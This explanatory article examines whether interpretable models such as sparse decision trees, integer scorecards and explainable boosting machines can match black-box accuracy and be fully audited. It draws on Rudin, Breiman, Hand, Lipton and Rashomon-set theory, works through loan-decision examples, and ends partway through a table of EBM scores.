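# Can interpretable models match black-box accuracy and stay fully auditable, and how can such claims be verified?

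## What the claim says

Banks, hospitals and courts use statistical models to turn facts about a person into a prediction, such as the chance that a borrower will default on a loan. In machine learning, a computer fits the model to past cases. Some models are short enough to read on one page. Others combine thousands of small rules or millions of numbers, and nobody can follow them from input to output. Many researchers have long assumed that the unreadable models predict better, so that anyone who wants a readable one must give up some accuracy. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that this trade-off must exist. The claim has two parts, either of which could be true without the other: a readable model can be as accurate as the best unreadable one, and outsiders can then check its decisions in full.

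### One loan application, two models

Suppose a loan applicant has missed one payment in the past year, has debts equal to 45% of yearly income, and has held the same job for four years. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 12%.

The lender could use a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests in which every path ends at a "leaf" that holds a prediction. This tree has five leaves. It predicts 31% for people with more than two missed payments. For everyone else, the next test is whether debt is above 40% of income. If it is, the prediction is 24% for people with less than two years in their job and 14% for the rest. If it isn't, the prediction is 9% for people with a short credit history and 3% for people with a long one. The applicant's prediction is 14%, and the lender refuses the loan.

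An auditor can read that rule in a minute and see that it doesn't test age or address. The auditor can also see that debt decided this case, since the same person with debt at 39% of income would have had a prediction of 9% or 3% and received the loan. The auditor can then ask the lender whether a cutoff at exactly 40% makes sense.

Now suppose the lender uses 500 trees with eight leaves each. A procedure called boosting fits them one after another, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The applicant falls into one leaf in every tree, and a program adds up the 500 leaf values and converts the total into a probability, say 13%. An auditor with the file can confirm the sum by running the program. The rule itself is much harder to read, because it consists of 3,500 tests and 4,000 leaf values. Debt may appear in hundreds of those tests, at different cut-offs, with an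 effect that depends on the other tests in the same tree. To learn what a debt of 39% would have changed, the auditor has to run the program again, and the answer for this applicant may not hold for the next.

The five-leaf tree is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can read and follow its own rule for turning inputs into an output. The ensemble is a black box, a term Rudin uses both for models too complicated for anyone to understand and for models their owners keep secret. If the lender refuses to show the five-leaf tree, it is also a black box to the applicant. COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret too, but its documentation suggests to Rudin that people could interpret it if the company published the formula.

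Lenders who keep the ensemble may add a post-hoc explanation, such as "your debt was too high", which a separate method produces after the model is trained. The explanation is faithful if it matches what the model used. Rudin argues that it cannot be faithful everywhere, because an explanation that agreed with the model completely could replace it. An explanation can also predict the model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model reached them. For example, a model might predict arrests from age and criminal record without using race. Both inputs correlate with race in US data, so a second model fitted to imitate the first could produce the explanation that the first model predicts an arrest because the person is black. That explanation would be false even if the second model imitated the first fairly accurately.

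### What "interpretable" can mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word, and he separated three senses of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, number and step has a plain meaning. The third sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, can be proven to reach a single solution, but Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

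A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Each test in the 500-tree ensemble is easy to understand ("debt above 40%?"), but nobody could simulate the whole ensemble. Lipton also argued that no family of models is inherently interpretable, since an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a short formula can be misleading. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other inputs include old age and infancy.

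Lipton's most problematic example for the claim of equal accuracy comes from clinical time series, where linear models approached the accuracy of a neural network only with heavily engineered inputs. A weight on an input that nobody can describe explains very little, so a model can gain accuracy by giving up decomposability while keeping its simple form. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark comparison, still sorts its candidates by the three senses and limits the depth of its standard decision trees so that they stay simulatable.

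### Four checks behind "fully auditable"

"Auditable" needs the same care, because an auditor may want to do any of four things.

Reading the whole rule means going through the entire model and knowing what it will do with any applicant. A person can do this with the five-leaf tree but not with the ensemble, even if the lender publishes every number in the ensemble.

Recomputing one decision is easier than reading the whole model. The auditor applies the rule to one applicant's inputs and gets the same output. This can be done by hand for the five-leaf tree but takes a computer for the ensemble. Lipton noted that even a decision tree can be far too big to read while each of its decisions stays easy to trace, because the number of branches can grow much faster than the length of the path that a single case takes.

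To replay the record, an auditor reruns a decision and checks whether the result matches the log. This requires the inputs as the lender held them at the time of the decision, the model version, the steps that prepared the data and any human override. A black box with good records passes this test, while even a five-leaf tree fails if the lender has overwritten the file. The inputs need particular scrutiny because they often contain errors. COMPAS can use more than 130 inputs, and Rudin estimates that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake.

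Verifying the output means checking the answer itself, regardless of what produced it. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, an August 2026 interview with AIhub, Rudin gives the example of software that outlines organs in medical images, where a black box is acceptable because a human can correct the outline afterwards. Loan decisions are much harder to verify. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), David Hand points out that a bank making 24-month loans has to wait two years for a full set of outcomes, and never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. An auditor of loan decisions therefore depends heavily on the other three checks.

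### Measuring accuracy

In the narrow sense, accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right. A useless model can have high accuracy when one outcome is rare. Hand analysed the records of 92,258 borrowers at a UK bank, of whom 8.86% turned out to be bad customers, so a rule that approved everyone would have been right 91% of the time. Researchers therefore often report AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. But AUC depends on who is in the sample. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from fertility medicine in which many obvious cases had inflated the reported AUC.

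Either number is meaningful only if it is measured on held-out test data, which are cases not used to fit the model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) gives a simulated example in which a random forest, a black box that combines many trees, had a low error on its training data and a much higher error on new data. A large ensemble has far more room to memorise chance patterns in the training data than a five-leaf tree does.

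### The dispute since 2001

The best-known statement of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is in Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He was a Berkeley statistician who had helped create CART, a standard method for growing decision trees, and he knew how useful a readable tree could be. After a study of delays in Colorado's criminal courts, he showed the judges a large tree with a split on one slow district, and overheard one judge tell another that he had known the people there were dragging their feet.

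Breiman based the grades on test errors for ten data sets, and the gap between single trees and forests varied widely. On diabetes records, a single tree misclassified 25.3% of cases and a forest 24.2%. On images of handwritten digits, the tree's error rate was 17.1% and the forest's was 6.2%. Breiman still drew a general conclusion: "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He advised pursuing accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

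Hand read similar evidence the other way. He took ten data sets at random and compared linear discriminant analysis, a linear method dating from 1936, with the best result he could find in the literature. His measure was the share of the possible improvement that the linear rule captured:

(m₀ − m_L) / (m₀ − m_T)

Here m₀ is the error from always guessing the most common class, m_L is the error of the linear rule, and m_T is the error of the best method. The linear rule's share of the best method's improvement over guessing was 85% at its lowest and above 90% in most cases. On the Segmentation data set, for instance, guessing gave an error of 76.0%, the linear rule 8.3% and the best method 1.4%, so the linear rule's share was 91%.

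The linear rule also made almost six times as many mistakes as the best method. Jerome Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, raised this objection and noted that in more than half of the data sets the linear rule's error was at least 45% higher. If a machine that reads postal codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to handle the misdirected mail, whatever share of the improvement the machine captured. Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, agreed that both readings of the table were right. He thought the ratio of errors suited postal codes, where the population of cases hardly changes, and that in lending a small advantage may not last.

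He had some evidence for that from the UK bank. A decision tree began with a lower cost of errors than a linear rule, but its lead faded at about the 40,000th customer. That is roughly when the bank could first have used either model, because it had to wait for the two-year loans to end before training them. The result supports stability as a reason to prefer simple models, though it comes from one bank in the 1990s. "Simple" is also a loose term, since the decision tree was the complicated model in this comparison.

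Rudin makes a stronger claim than Hand but limits it to data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past offences. On such data, she often finds no significant difference in performance between complex models and much simpler ones. For example, a list of three rules using age, sex and prior offences matched COMPAS's error rates on records from Broward County, Florida. In her work on New York's power grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, and the larger gains came after engineers had read the models and helped to correct the data. The grid case is weaker support for equal accuracy than it looks, because a black box can also train on the corrected data.

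Rudin and colleagues see no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but they accept that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be very small. The five-leaf tree might well be less accurate than the 500 trees. A generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per input, could replace the small tree, but a reader would then have to study a page of curves instead of four tests.

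Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, disagrees with Breiman on this point. She argues that by "simple" he seems to have meant linear models and CART trees. CART picks its splits by rules of thumb without searching for the best tree overall, so a good small tree could exist even where CART did poorly. She also cites Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac, who told Breiman in 2001 that his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman called that an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm, at least where outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical records can end up differently.

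She has not softened this claim since. In the AIhub interview, she says "it's just not true" that black boxes must be more accurate for loan decisions, criminal risk and many problems in healthcare. She argues that such data are too noisy to support the extra complexity, so many different models, known together as the Rashomon set, fit about equally well. A report of her April 2026 keynote, INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), describes small scoring systems that matched black boxes in a public contest on loan defaults. It also describes a simplified model for predicting breast cancer from mammograms that performed "nearly as well" as the original. Whether "nearly" is good enough depends on how much loss of accuracy one was ready to accept beforehand.

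Most people expect black boxes to be more accurate than interpretable models on images and language, and Rudin partly agrees. She writes that enormously complex neural networks dominate both fields, and she attributes this to the lack of noise in the data, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Friedman likewise expected modern methods to gain most in science and engineering, where the boundaries between classes are often intricate. Lipton warned that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model able to match human abilities on complex tasks. Rudin and colleagues answer that some neural networks for images have become substantially more interpretable without losing accuracy. However, these networks are interpretable in the sense that they show their intermediate steps visually, which is well short of a rule that someone can read from end to end. Rudin told AIhub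 that nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for large language models.

### What would make the claim true or false

People in this dispute often defend claims of different strength. The weakest is that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is not universal, which can be shown with a single readable model that does as well as anything else on its task, such as Hoadley's scorecard. The strongest is that readable models can always match black boxes, and one task with a lasting gap is enough to refute it. The claim worth testing lies between these two. It is that for a given kind of task, such as lending decisions from tabular data, an interpretable model usually comes within a small margin, fixed in advance, of the best black box on held-out data.

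Unequal effort can bias that test in either direction. A badly fitted tree makes the black box look necessary, which is Rudin's complaint about CART, and a carelessly tuned ensemble makes the tree look better than it is. Hoadley joked that if Breiman saw the scorecard's results, he would build a forest that beat it, and if Fair Isaac then saw the forest's results, it would build a better scorecard. Hand repeats this as the "ping-pong theorem".

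The claim of full auditability fails if the accuracy figure comes from one model and a different model passes the checks. For example, a lender who reports the AUC of a 500-tree model and gives the auditor a post-hoc explanation has not shown that the accurate model is itself readable. The claim also fails, though less visibly, if a model's formula is readable but nobody can interpret its inputs.

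Molnar and colleagues recommend starting with simple models and moving to a complex one only if the gain is significant and relevant, which they admit is a judgment call. Rudin has proposed two rules that would take part of that judgment away from the seller. The stricter rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so it would at least have to try them.

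## What mathematics shows about simple and complex models

A five-leaf tree also counts as a 500-tree ensemble in which 499 trees add nothing. The best possible ensemble is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible five-leaf tree, since the tree is one of the ensembles that a lender could have chosen. The same reasoning applies whenever someone narrows a class of models to the readable ones. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, write it as

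R*(H) ≤ R*(H_I)

Here H is the full class of models, H_I is the subset people judge interpretable, and R* is the lowest error rate any model in a class could reach on the whole population.

The inequality allows for a tie. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) says a trade-off arises only when no interpretable model is among the accurate ones, and it calls the accuracy lost the "price" of interpretability. The mathematical question is when that loss is zero or small enough to ignore.

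### When a restriction helps

A lender can't pick the best model in a class, because that would take data on every future applicant. Instead, it picks the model that makes the fewest mistakes on past loans. Dziugaite and colleagues split that model's error into two parts. The approximation error is R*, the error of the best model in the class. The estimation error is the additional error that comes from choosing a model based on a limited sample. Narrowing the class can't reduce the approximation error, but it often reduces the estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer models that fit the sample by chance.

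Suppose the best five-leaf tree is wrong about 14% of applicants and the best ensemble is wrong about 12%. Training on only 500 past loans might add 1 percentage point to the tree's error rate and 5 to the ensemble's, so the tree would be more accurate, with an error rate of 15% compared with 17%. With 500,000 loans, both increases would be close to zero, and the ensemble's error rate would be nearly 2 points lower than the tree's.

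How many loans are enough depends on how flexible the class is. A common measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way. In a standard bound, the estimation error is at most roughly the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of cases. Once the cases far outnumber the VC dimension of the full class, there is little estimation error left for the restriction to reduce, and any difference in accuracy comes almost entirely from approximation error. With fewer cases, the restriction may help, hurt or make no difference.

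One exception favours complex models. If the full class contains a model with almost no error, the bound can fall to roughly the ratio itself, without the square root. For a ratio of one-hundredth, the bound is then about 0.01 instead of 0.1. A simple class that can't get close to zero error doesn't get this tighter bound, so it may lose the advantage of its small size. This fits Rudin's observation that complex networks dominate on images, where the labels contain little noise.

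### Counting the good models

The price of interpretability depends on what the good models in H look like, so Rudin and her co-authors study all of them together. For a class of models F, they collect every model that does nearly as well as the best one:

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε}

The Rashomon set contains every model in a class F whose loss L, the average penalty for mistakes on the training data, is within a tolerance ε of the best model's loss. If the loss is the error rate, the best model has an error of 20% and ε is 1 percentage point, then the set contains every model in F with an error of 21% or less. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, also define the Rashomon ratio, which is the share of all models in F that belong to the set. For models with continuous weights, they calculate this share from volumes instead of counts.

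A Rashomon set can contain a huge number of models and still be a tiny fraction of its class. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, found 10¹² trees on the COMPAS data that scored within 15% of the best tree, counting both errors and a small penalty for each leaf. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, cite a count of 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of depth 4 for just 20 yes-no inputs, and an estimate that even large Rashomon sets, with a tolerance of 5 points, make up only about 10⁻³⁷ percent of their class.

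### From many good models to a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. Call the complex class F₂ and the simple class inside it F₁. They first suppose that at least one model in F₁ comes within γ of the best model in F₂ on the whole population. A lender can then ignore F₂ and fit a model from F₁. For a loss between 0 and 1, the fitted model's training loss is, with probability at least 1 − α, no higher than

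L(best in F₂) + γ + √(log(1/α) / 2n)

where L(best in F₂) is measured on the whole population and n is the number of training cases. For 10,000 cases and α = 0.5%, the last term is 1.6 percentage points. A small class also leaves little room for lucky fits, so the training loss is a fair guide to the loss on new cases.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr first estimate the chance that F₁ contains such a model in a case they call artificial, where F₁ is a random sample from F₂. Suppose that F₂ has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. If F₁ has 526 models, the chance that all of them miss the good 1% is 0.99⁵²⁶, or about half a percent. For the same chance, F₁ would need 104 models if 5% were good and 5,156 if only 0.1% were good.

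These numbers illustrate the intuition but guarantee very little about real trees, because nobody picks readable models at random and real ratios can be far smaller than 0.1%. With a ratio of 10⁻³⁷ percent, a random F₁ would need about 5 × 10³⁹ models to have the same chance of containing a good one.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr therefore replace chance with two assumptions. The first is that the loss is smooth, meaning that a small change in a model's predictions changes its loss by at most K times as much. The second is that every good model in F₂ has a model from F₁ within some small distance δ. Every ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set then contains a simple model, so the set has at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls it can hold. A larger set can hold more balls, which guarantees more simple models.

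This result depends mostly on the assumption about distance. If a simple model lies within δ of the best complex one, smoothness alone implies that its loss is at most Kδ higher, whatever the size of the Rashomon set. The size of the set affects how many such models there are, which matters to someone who also wants a model to be fair or to use particular inputs. The accuracy of the simple class depends on whether it can approximate the complex one without becoming too big to read.

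A decision tree may need a great many leaves to do this. It makes the same prediction for everyone in a leaf, so it approximates a smooth curve by a series of steps. Semenova, Rudin and Parr cite a result from approximation theory that the error of such a model with N steps and d inputs is at most a constant times N^(−1/d). Halving this bound takes twice as many steps with one input and 1,024 times as many with ten. A tree with that many leaves would satisfy the theorem but be too large for anyone to read.

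Semenova, Rudin and Parr admit that most of their conditions are hard to check on real data, so they suggest an indirect sign. If several different algorithms do about equally well on a data set without overfitting, its Rashomon set may be large, and it's worth looking for a simple model. They also used 52 public data sets to measure how the ratio changes as the model class grows. In every case, the training error of the best model fell at first, while the ratio grew or stayed about the same. Then the error levelled off and the ratio shrank. This is useful evidence against needlessly deep trees. It's weaker evidence about black boxes, because the classes tested were trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree, not large ensembles.

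### The argument from noise

Noise makes simple and complex models harder to tell apart. Suppose that a model gets a share a of test cases right, and someone then flips a share ρ of the test labels at random. A correct prediction still counts as correct if its label stayed the same, and a wrong one counts as correct if its label flipped. The measured accuracy becomes

a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a)ρ = (1 − 2ρ)a + ρ

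With ρ = 0.2, a model that was 99% accurate scores 79.4% and one that was 95% accurate scores 77.0%. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.4, so an evaluator would need nearly three times as many test cases to detect it with the same confidence.

But the flips did not improve the simpler model, which still makes five mistakes per hundred cases on the original labels, while the other model makes one. If the noise comes from clerical errors, a lender who picks the simpler model loses the full 4 points of accuracy, though the test shows a gap of only 2.4. If the noise comes from chance events in borrowers' lives, such as losing a job, the flipped labels are what really happened, and the more accurate model would have gained the lender only 2.4 points. Most of Rudin's examples are of this second kind.

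Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noise leads analysts to simpler models. Randomly flipping labels raises the variance of the loss across cases. For a model with 5% error, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. If each label has a 20% chance of being flipped (ρ = 0.2), the model's measured error rises to 23% and the variance to about 0.18. A higher variance allows a wider gap between training error and true error, and the main term in their bound on that gap nearly doubles in this example. An analyst who checks models on held-out data sees the gap and switches to a simpler class. On four data sets, the trees chosen by cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out parts of the data) became shallower as the researchers added noise.

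The last step is to show that simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios. Semenova and colleagues prove this for fully grown decision trees under two main assumptions: every leaf of every good tree gets clearly more cases right than wrong, and some of the inputs are too weak to produce a good tree on their own. They also computed ratios for trees or linear models on 19 data sets, and the ratios fell as the models became more complex. Because many good models remain in the simpler class, the analyst may find an even simpler one.

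However, the ratio compares each model with the best one in its own class. If all the models in a class are equally bad, its ratio is 1. The analyst's test on held-out data, not the ratio, shows that the simpler class performs as well as the more complex one, and only for one data set. The test may also not lead to a readable model. In the same experiments, the best number of trees in a boosted ensemble also fell as noise increased, but a smaller ensemble can still be far too big to read. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and the size of the Rashomon set rests mostly on experiments.

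Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, put a number on the effect. They consider methods that minimise the error rate plus a penalty λ for each unit of complexity, such as a leaf. If L is the error on clean labels and R is the number of leaves, the quantity to minimise on noisy labels is

(1 − 2ρ)L + ρ + λR

Dividing by 1 − 2ρ and dropping the constant gives L + [λ / (1 − 2ρ)]R. Fitting to noisy labels is therefore the same as fitting to clean labels with a larger penalty. For example, if λ is 1 percentage point per leaf and ρ is 0.2, another leaf is worth adding only if it reduces error on the clean labels by at least 1.67 percentage points.

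This explains why the best tree gets smaller, but the smaller tree may be less accurate. Boner and colleagues prove that the best model under noise either has the same complexity and clean error as before, or is simpler and has a higher clean error. If there is no penalty, uniform flips don't change which model is best. The theorem averages over all the ways the labels could have flipped, and it assumes that every label is equally likely to flip, which may not be true of real records. In their experiments on recidivism and credit data, accuracy on clean test cases stayed very stable as the trees shrank. Their slides for the paper list trees with four to ten leaves that matched black boxes on eight such data sets.

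Rudin describes these results more strongly. She told AIhub's Ella Scallan that she had turned to proofs because they are harder to dispute than experiments, and that simple models will perform as well as complex ones "under very general conditions" when data are noisy. Her 2025 essay on Breiman is more careful, requiring both enough noise to produce many good models and a simple class of models that can represent the complex class sufficiently well. The second condition makes the argument much sounder, but it is also the hardest part to establish for a real tabular dataset.

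### Where simple classes fail

Suppose k inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and each case is labeled by its parity, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knows all the bits but one can still only guess the label, because the missing bit decides it.

A generalized additive model (GAM) without interaction terms can't learn parity, because no single bit helps predict it. With enough data, a GAM fitted to predict probabilities with the usual losses predicts 50% for every case, which is no better than chance. An additive score with a hand-picked cutoff can do somewhat better. With two bits, answering "odd" whenever there is at least one 1 is right for three of the four combinations. With ten bits, answering "odd" for five or more ones is right 62% of the time, and the advantage over guessing shrinks as the number of bits grows.

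A decision tree can represent parity exactly, but only if every path tests every bit, since a leaf that skips one contains as many odd cases as even ones. That takes 2^k leaves for k bits, which is 1,024 for ten bits and more than a million for twenty. Simple models also fall short when the labels are noisy. If 20% of the labels flip, the full tree is still 80% accurate and the GAM stays at 50%.

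Parity is an extreme example, and it would be strange if loan defaults worked this way. Anyone can also follow its rule, which is to count the ones and check whether the total is odd. An analyst who suspected this could add the total as a new column, and a single zigzag curve on that column would then solve the problem. So the example rules out accurate small trees and GAMs on the original inputs, but not every readable model. Milder forms of the problem do occur in practice. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, reports that single trees match black boxes primarily in noisy domains and that a gap remains elsewhere.

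### Finding a model that exists

Even when a short, accurate rule exists, it may be very hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three clauses, such as "refuse if the applicant has missed a payment and has high debt, or has a new job and no savings, or has a short credit history and a large loan". No algorithm can reliably learn accurate rules of this form in time that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

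The task becomes feasible if the answer doesn't have to be readable. Any three-clause rule can also be written as a long list of requirements, each met if at least one of three conditions holds. An algorithm can learn this list efficiently by treating every possible triple of conditions as an input. With 20 yes-no inputs and their opposites, there are 40³ = 64,000 triples. Both forms make identical decisions, but the readable one is hard to find computationally.

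Finding the best small decision tree is also NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case, but many practical cases are now manageable. Xin and colleagues wrote TreeFARMS, the first program to list the whole Rashomon set of sparse decision trees for real data. It builds trees piece by piece and counts the mistakes in the leaves that are already final. If these mistakes plus the penalty for leaves would exceed the limit even if the unfinished leaves were perfect, the program discards the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it. It can rule out more trees by looking for people with identical inputs but different outcomes, since no tree can be right about all of them.

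TreeFARMS needs a lot of memory. Heile and colleagues offer a faster alternative, PRAXIS, which quickly completes each partial tree with a rough method and drops the split if the result is over the limit. This can discard a good tree whose rough version looked bad, so its list may be incomplete. Where the researchers could check PRAXIS against an exact list, it recovered at least 98% of the trees on average. On the COMPAS data, it took 0.09 seconds, while TreeFARMS took 65 seconds. On a data set about customers leaving a company, with 472 yes-no inputs, PRAXIS took 35 seconds, while SORTeD, an exact program, took more than 34 hours.

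An exact search can also test Rudin's objection that CART may miss good trees. If the search finds no tree that meets the limit, none of that size exists for those inputs and that training sample. But the limit usually depends on the best *tree*, so a million trees could lie within 3% of that tree and all be less accurate than a boosted ensemble.

Mathematicians can therefore prove that an accurate simple model exists if a simple class of models approximates the complex class closely enough. They can't guarantee that a lender will find that model in reasonable time. They also can't show from the theorems alone that such a model exists for a given loan table, because the key conditions concern a population that nobody observes in full. The lender still has to fit both kinds of model and compare them on held-out cases.

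## How interpretable models for tables are fitted

Each method for fitting a readable model to a table limits the number of leaves in a tree, the points on a scorecard, the number of inputs that can act together, or the length of a formula. A program then searches for the most accurate model within that limit. A model within the limit can still be unreadable, and each method can fail in a different way.

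### Sparse decision trees

CART and similar programs grow a tree greedily: at each step they pick the test that best separates defaulters from repayers, and they never go back, so a poor first test stays at the top. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, objected that users of these programs can't tell how far their tree is from the best one. Their own program, GOSDT, looks for the tree that minimises

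(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of leaves)

As before, λ is the penalty for each leaf. If λ is 1 percentage point and the table has 1,000 loans, each leaf adds the same penalty as 10 mistakes.

GOSDT avoids trying every tree, as does TreeFARMS, which builds on it. For each group of borrowers, GOSDT keeps an upper and a lower bound on the loss, which is the number of mistakes plus a penalty for each leaf. The upper bound is a loss it can already achieve, and the lower bound is a loss that no subtree could beat. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted. A first test on missed payments splits the borrowers into a group of 700 with 70 defaulters and a group of 300 with 70 repayers. Predicting "repay" for the first group and "default" for the second makes 140 mistakes, and the penalty for two leaves brings the loss to 160.

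Next, the program evaluates region as the first test, which would split the borrowers into two halves with 150 defaulters each. A single leaf for either half would score 160 by itself, where lower is better. Splitting a half takes at least two leaves, which add 20 to its score. If borrowers with identical inputs but different outcomes make 60 mistakes unavoidable in one half and 65 in the other, the two halves score at least 60 + 20 = 80 and 65 + 20 = 85. Their total of 165 is worse than the best score so far, 160, so GOSDT can discard every tree that starts with region without growing any of them.

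The program also stores its result for each group of borrowers, so if two paths lead to the same group, it solves that group only once. When the two bounds for the whole table meet, the program has proved that its tree is optimal. If someone stops it early, it reports the remaining gap between the bounds.

This proof covers only the training data, the chosen λ and the yes-no tests given to the program. A column such as income has to become a long list of tests, one for each gap between neighbouring values. To shorten the list, some programs skip any cut-off that falls between two neighbouring cases with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues built a small data set on which doing this lowered the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

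Exact search also becomes slow as trees get deeper. With 100 yes-no inputs and five levels, the worst case is about 200⁵, or 320 billion, subproblems. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) found that greedy choices hurt a tree most near the top and very little near the leaves. Their program, SPLIT, tries every combination of tests for the first few levels, assuming the levels below will be chosen greedily. It then replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. On a data set of bike rentals, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000. Babbar and colleagues prove that SPLIT never does worse on the training objective than a greedy tree under the same constraints, but SPLIT doesn't provide exact search's proof that no better tree exists.

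The auditor gets a diagram and can follow any case down a single path. Babbar and colleagues cite studies in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to understand. One of these studies found that, for the same number of leaves, deep trees were easier than shallow ones, so the number of leaves matters more than the depth. An auditor should therefore ask how the lender chose λ, since a lender could keep lowering it until the tree matched a black box and still call the result a decision tree. Many other trees may also be nearly as good as the optimal one, like the trillion that Xin and colleagues counted on the COMPAS data, so the proof of optimality doesn't show that this is the only rule that fits the data well.

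### Scorecards with whole-number points

A scoring system asks a handful of yes-no questions, gives points for each answer and converts the total into a risk. Hospitals and lenders like these because staff can work out the score by hand. RiskSLIM, a program by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, chooses the points to minimise

average of log(1 + exp(−y × score)) + C × (number of questions used)

Here y is +1 for borrowers who defaulted and −1 for those who repaid, and the score is a starting value plus the points. The first part is small when defaulters have high scores and repayers have low ones. C is the penalty for each question, just as λ is the penalty for each leaf. All points must be whole numbers in a small range, such as −5 to 5.

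Suppose a card starts at −5 and gives 1 point for a missed payment, 2 for debt above 40% of income and 2 for less than two years in a job. The loan applicant with one missed payment, debt at 45% of income and four years in the same job gets 3 points, for a score of −2. The risk is 1 / (1 + e²), or 11.9%. One more point would raise it to 26.9%, and this card can't produce a risk between those two values.

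Fitting ordinary weights and then rounding them to build such a card can seriously distort the model. Weights of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.4 become 0, 1 and 1, so the first question drops out and the other two count equally. RiskSLIM avoids this by searching over whole numbers directly. It uses bounds to discard groups of cards, much as GOSDT does with trees, and can prove that a card is optimal. FasterRisk, a later program from Rudin's group, runs faster but does not prove optimality. It finds a few good models with ordinary weights, multiplies the weights by various factors before rounding, and then divides the total by the same factor. With a factor of 3, the weights above become 1.2, 2.7 and 4.2, which round to 1, 3 and 4 and roughly keep their proportions.

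A short card is the easiest of these models to read and recompute, but its weak point is the choices made in building it. Someone had to reduce debt to whether it is above 40%, so an applicant at 40.1% gets 2 more points than one at 39.9%. The card doesn't show which other cut-offs the lender tried or how many other cards did equally well.

### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) replaces the points with a curve for each input. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first implementation as part of a free Microsoft package. The model is

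g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

For loans, E[y] is the predicted probability of default, p. The function g converts p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which are convenient to add up because they can be any number. The term β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fⱼₖ is a table of scores for a pair of inputs.

All the curves start flat. The program takes one input, say debt, and fits a tiny tree to the remaining errors using only debt. According to InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* page, the tree has two leaves by default, and for yes-no outcomes the learning rate is 0.015, so only a small fraction of each tree's correction is added to the curve. The program does the same for each input in turn, and keeps cycling through them until predictions on cases it has set aside stop improving. It repeats this process on 14 different samples of the data and averages the results.

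The finished model contains thousands of small trees, but people can still read it because each tree uses only one input. The program can add up all the trees for debt, for example, and store the result as one lookup table. It couldn't do this for the 500-tree ensemble, where a single tree mixes several inputs. Once the single-input curves are finished, the program ranks all possible pairs of inputs by how much each pair would reduce the remaining error. The best pairs get two-way tables, which the software draws as heatmaps.

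An EBM then makes a prediction by looking up scores and adding them, as InterpretML's *EBM Internals* shows in code. Suppose the model has the following scores for the same loan applicant. The right-hand column shows what would change if debt were 39% of income.

| Term | Debt at 45% | Debt at 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| One missed payment | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Debt | +0.55 | +0.10 |
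| Four years in job | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Debt and job together | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Total (log-odds) | −1.80 | −2.20 |
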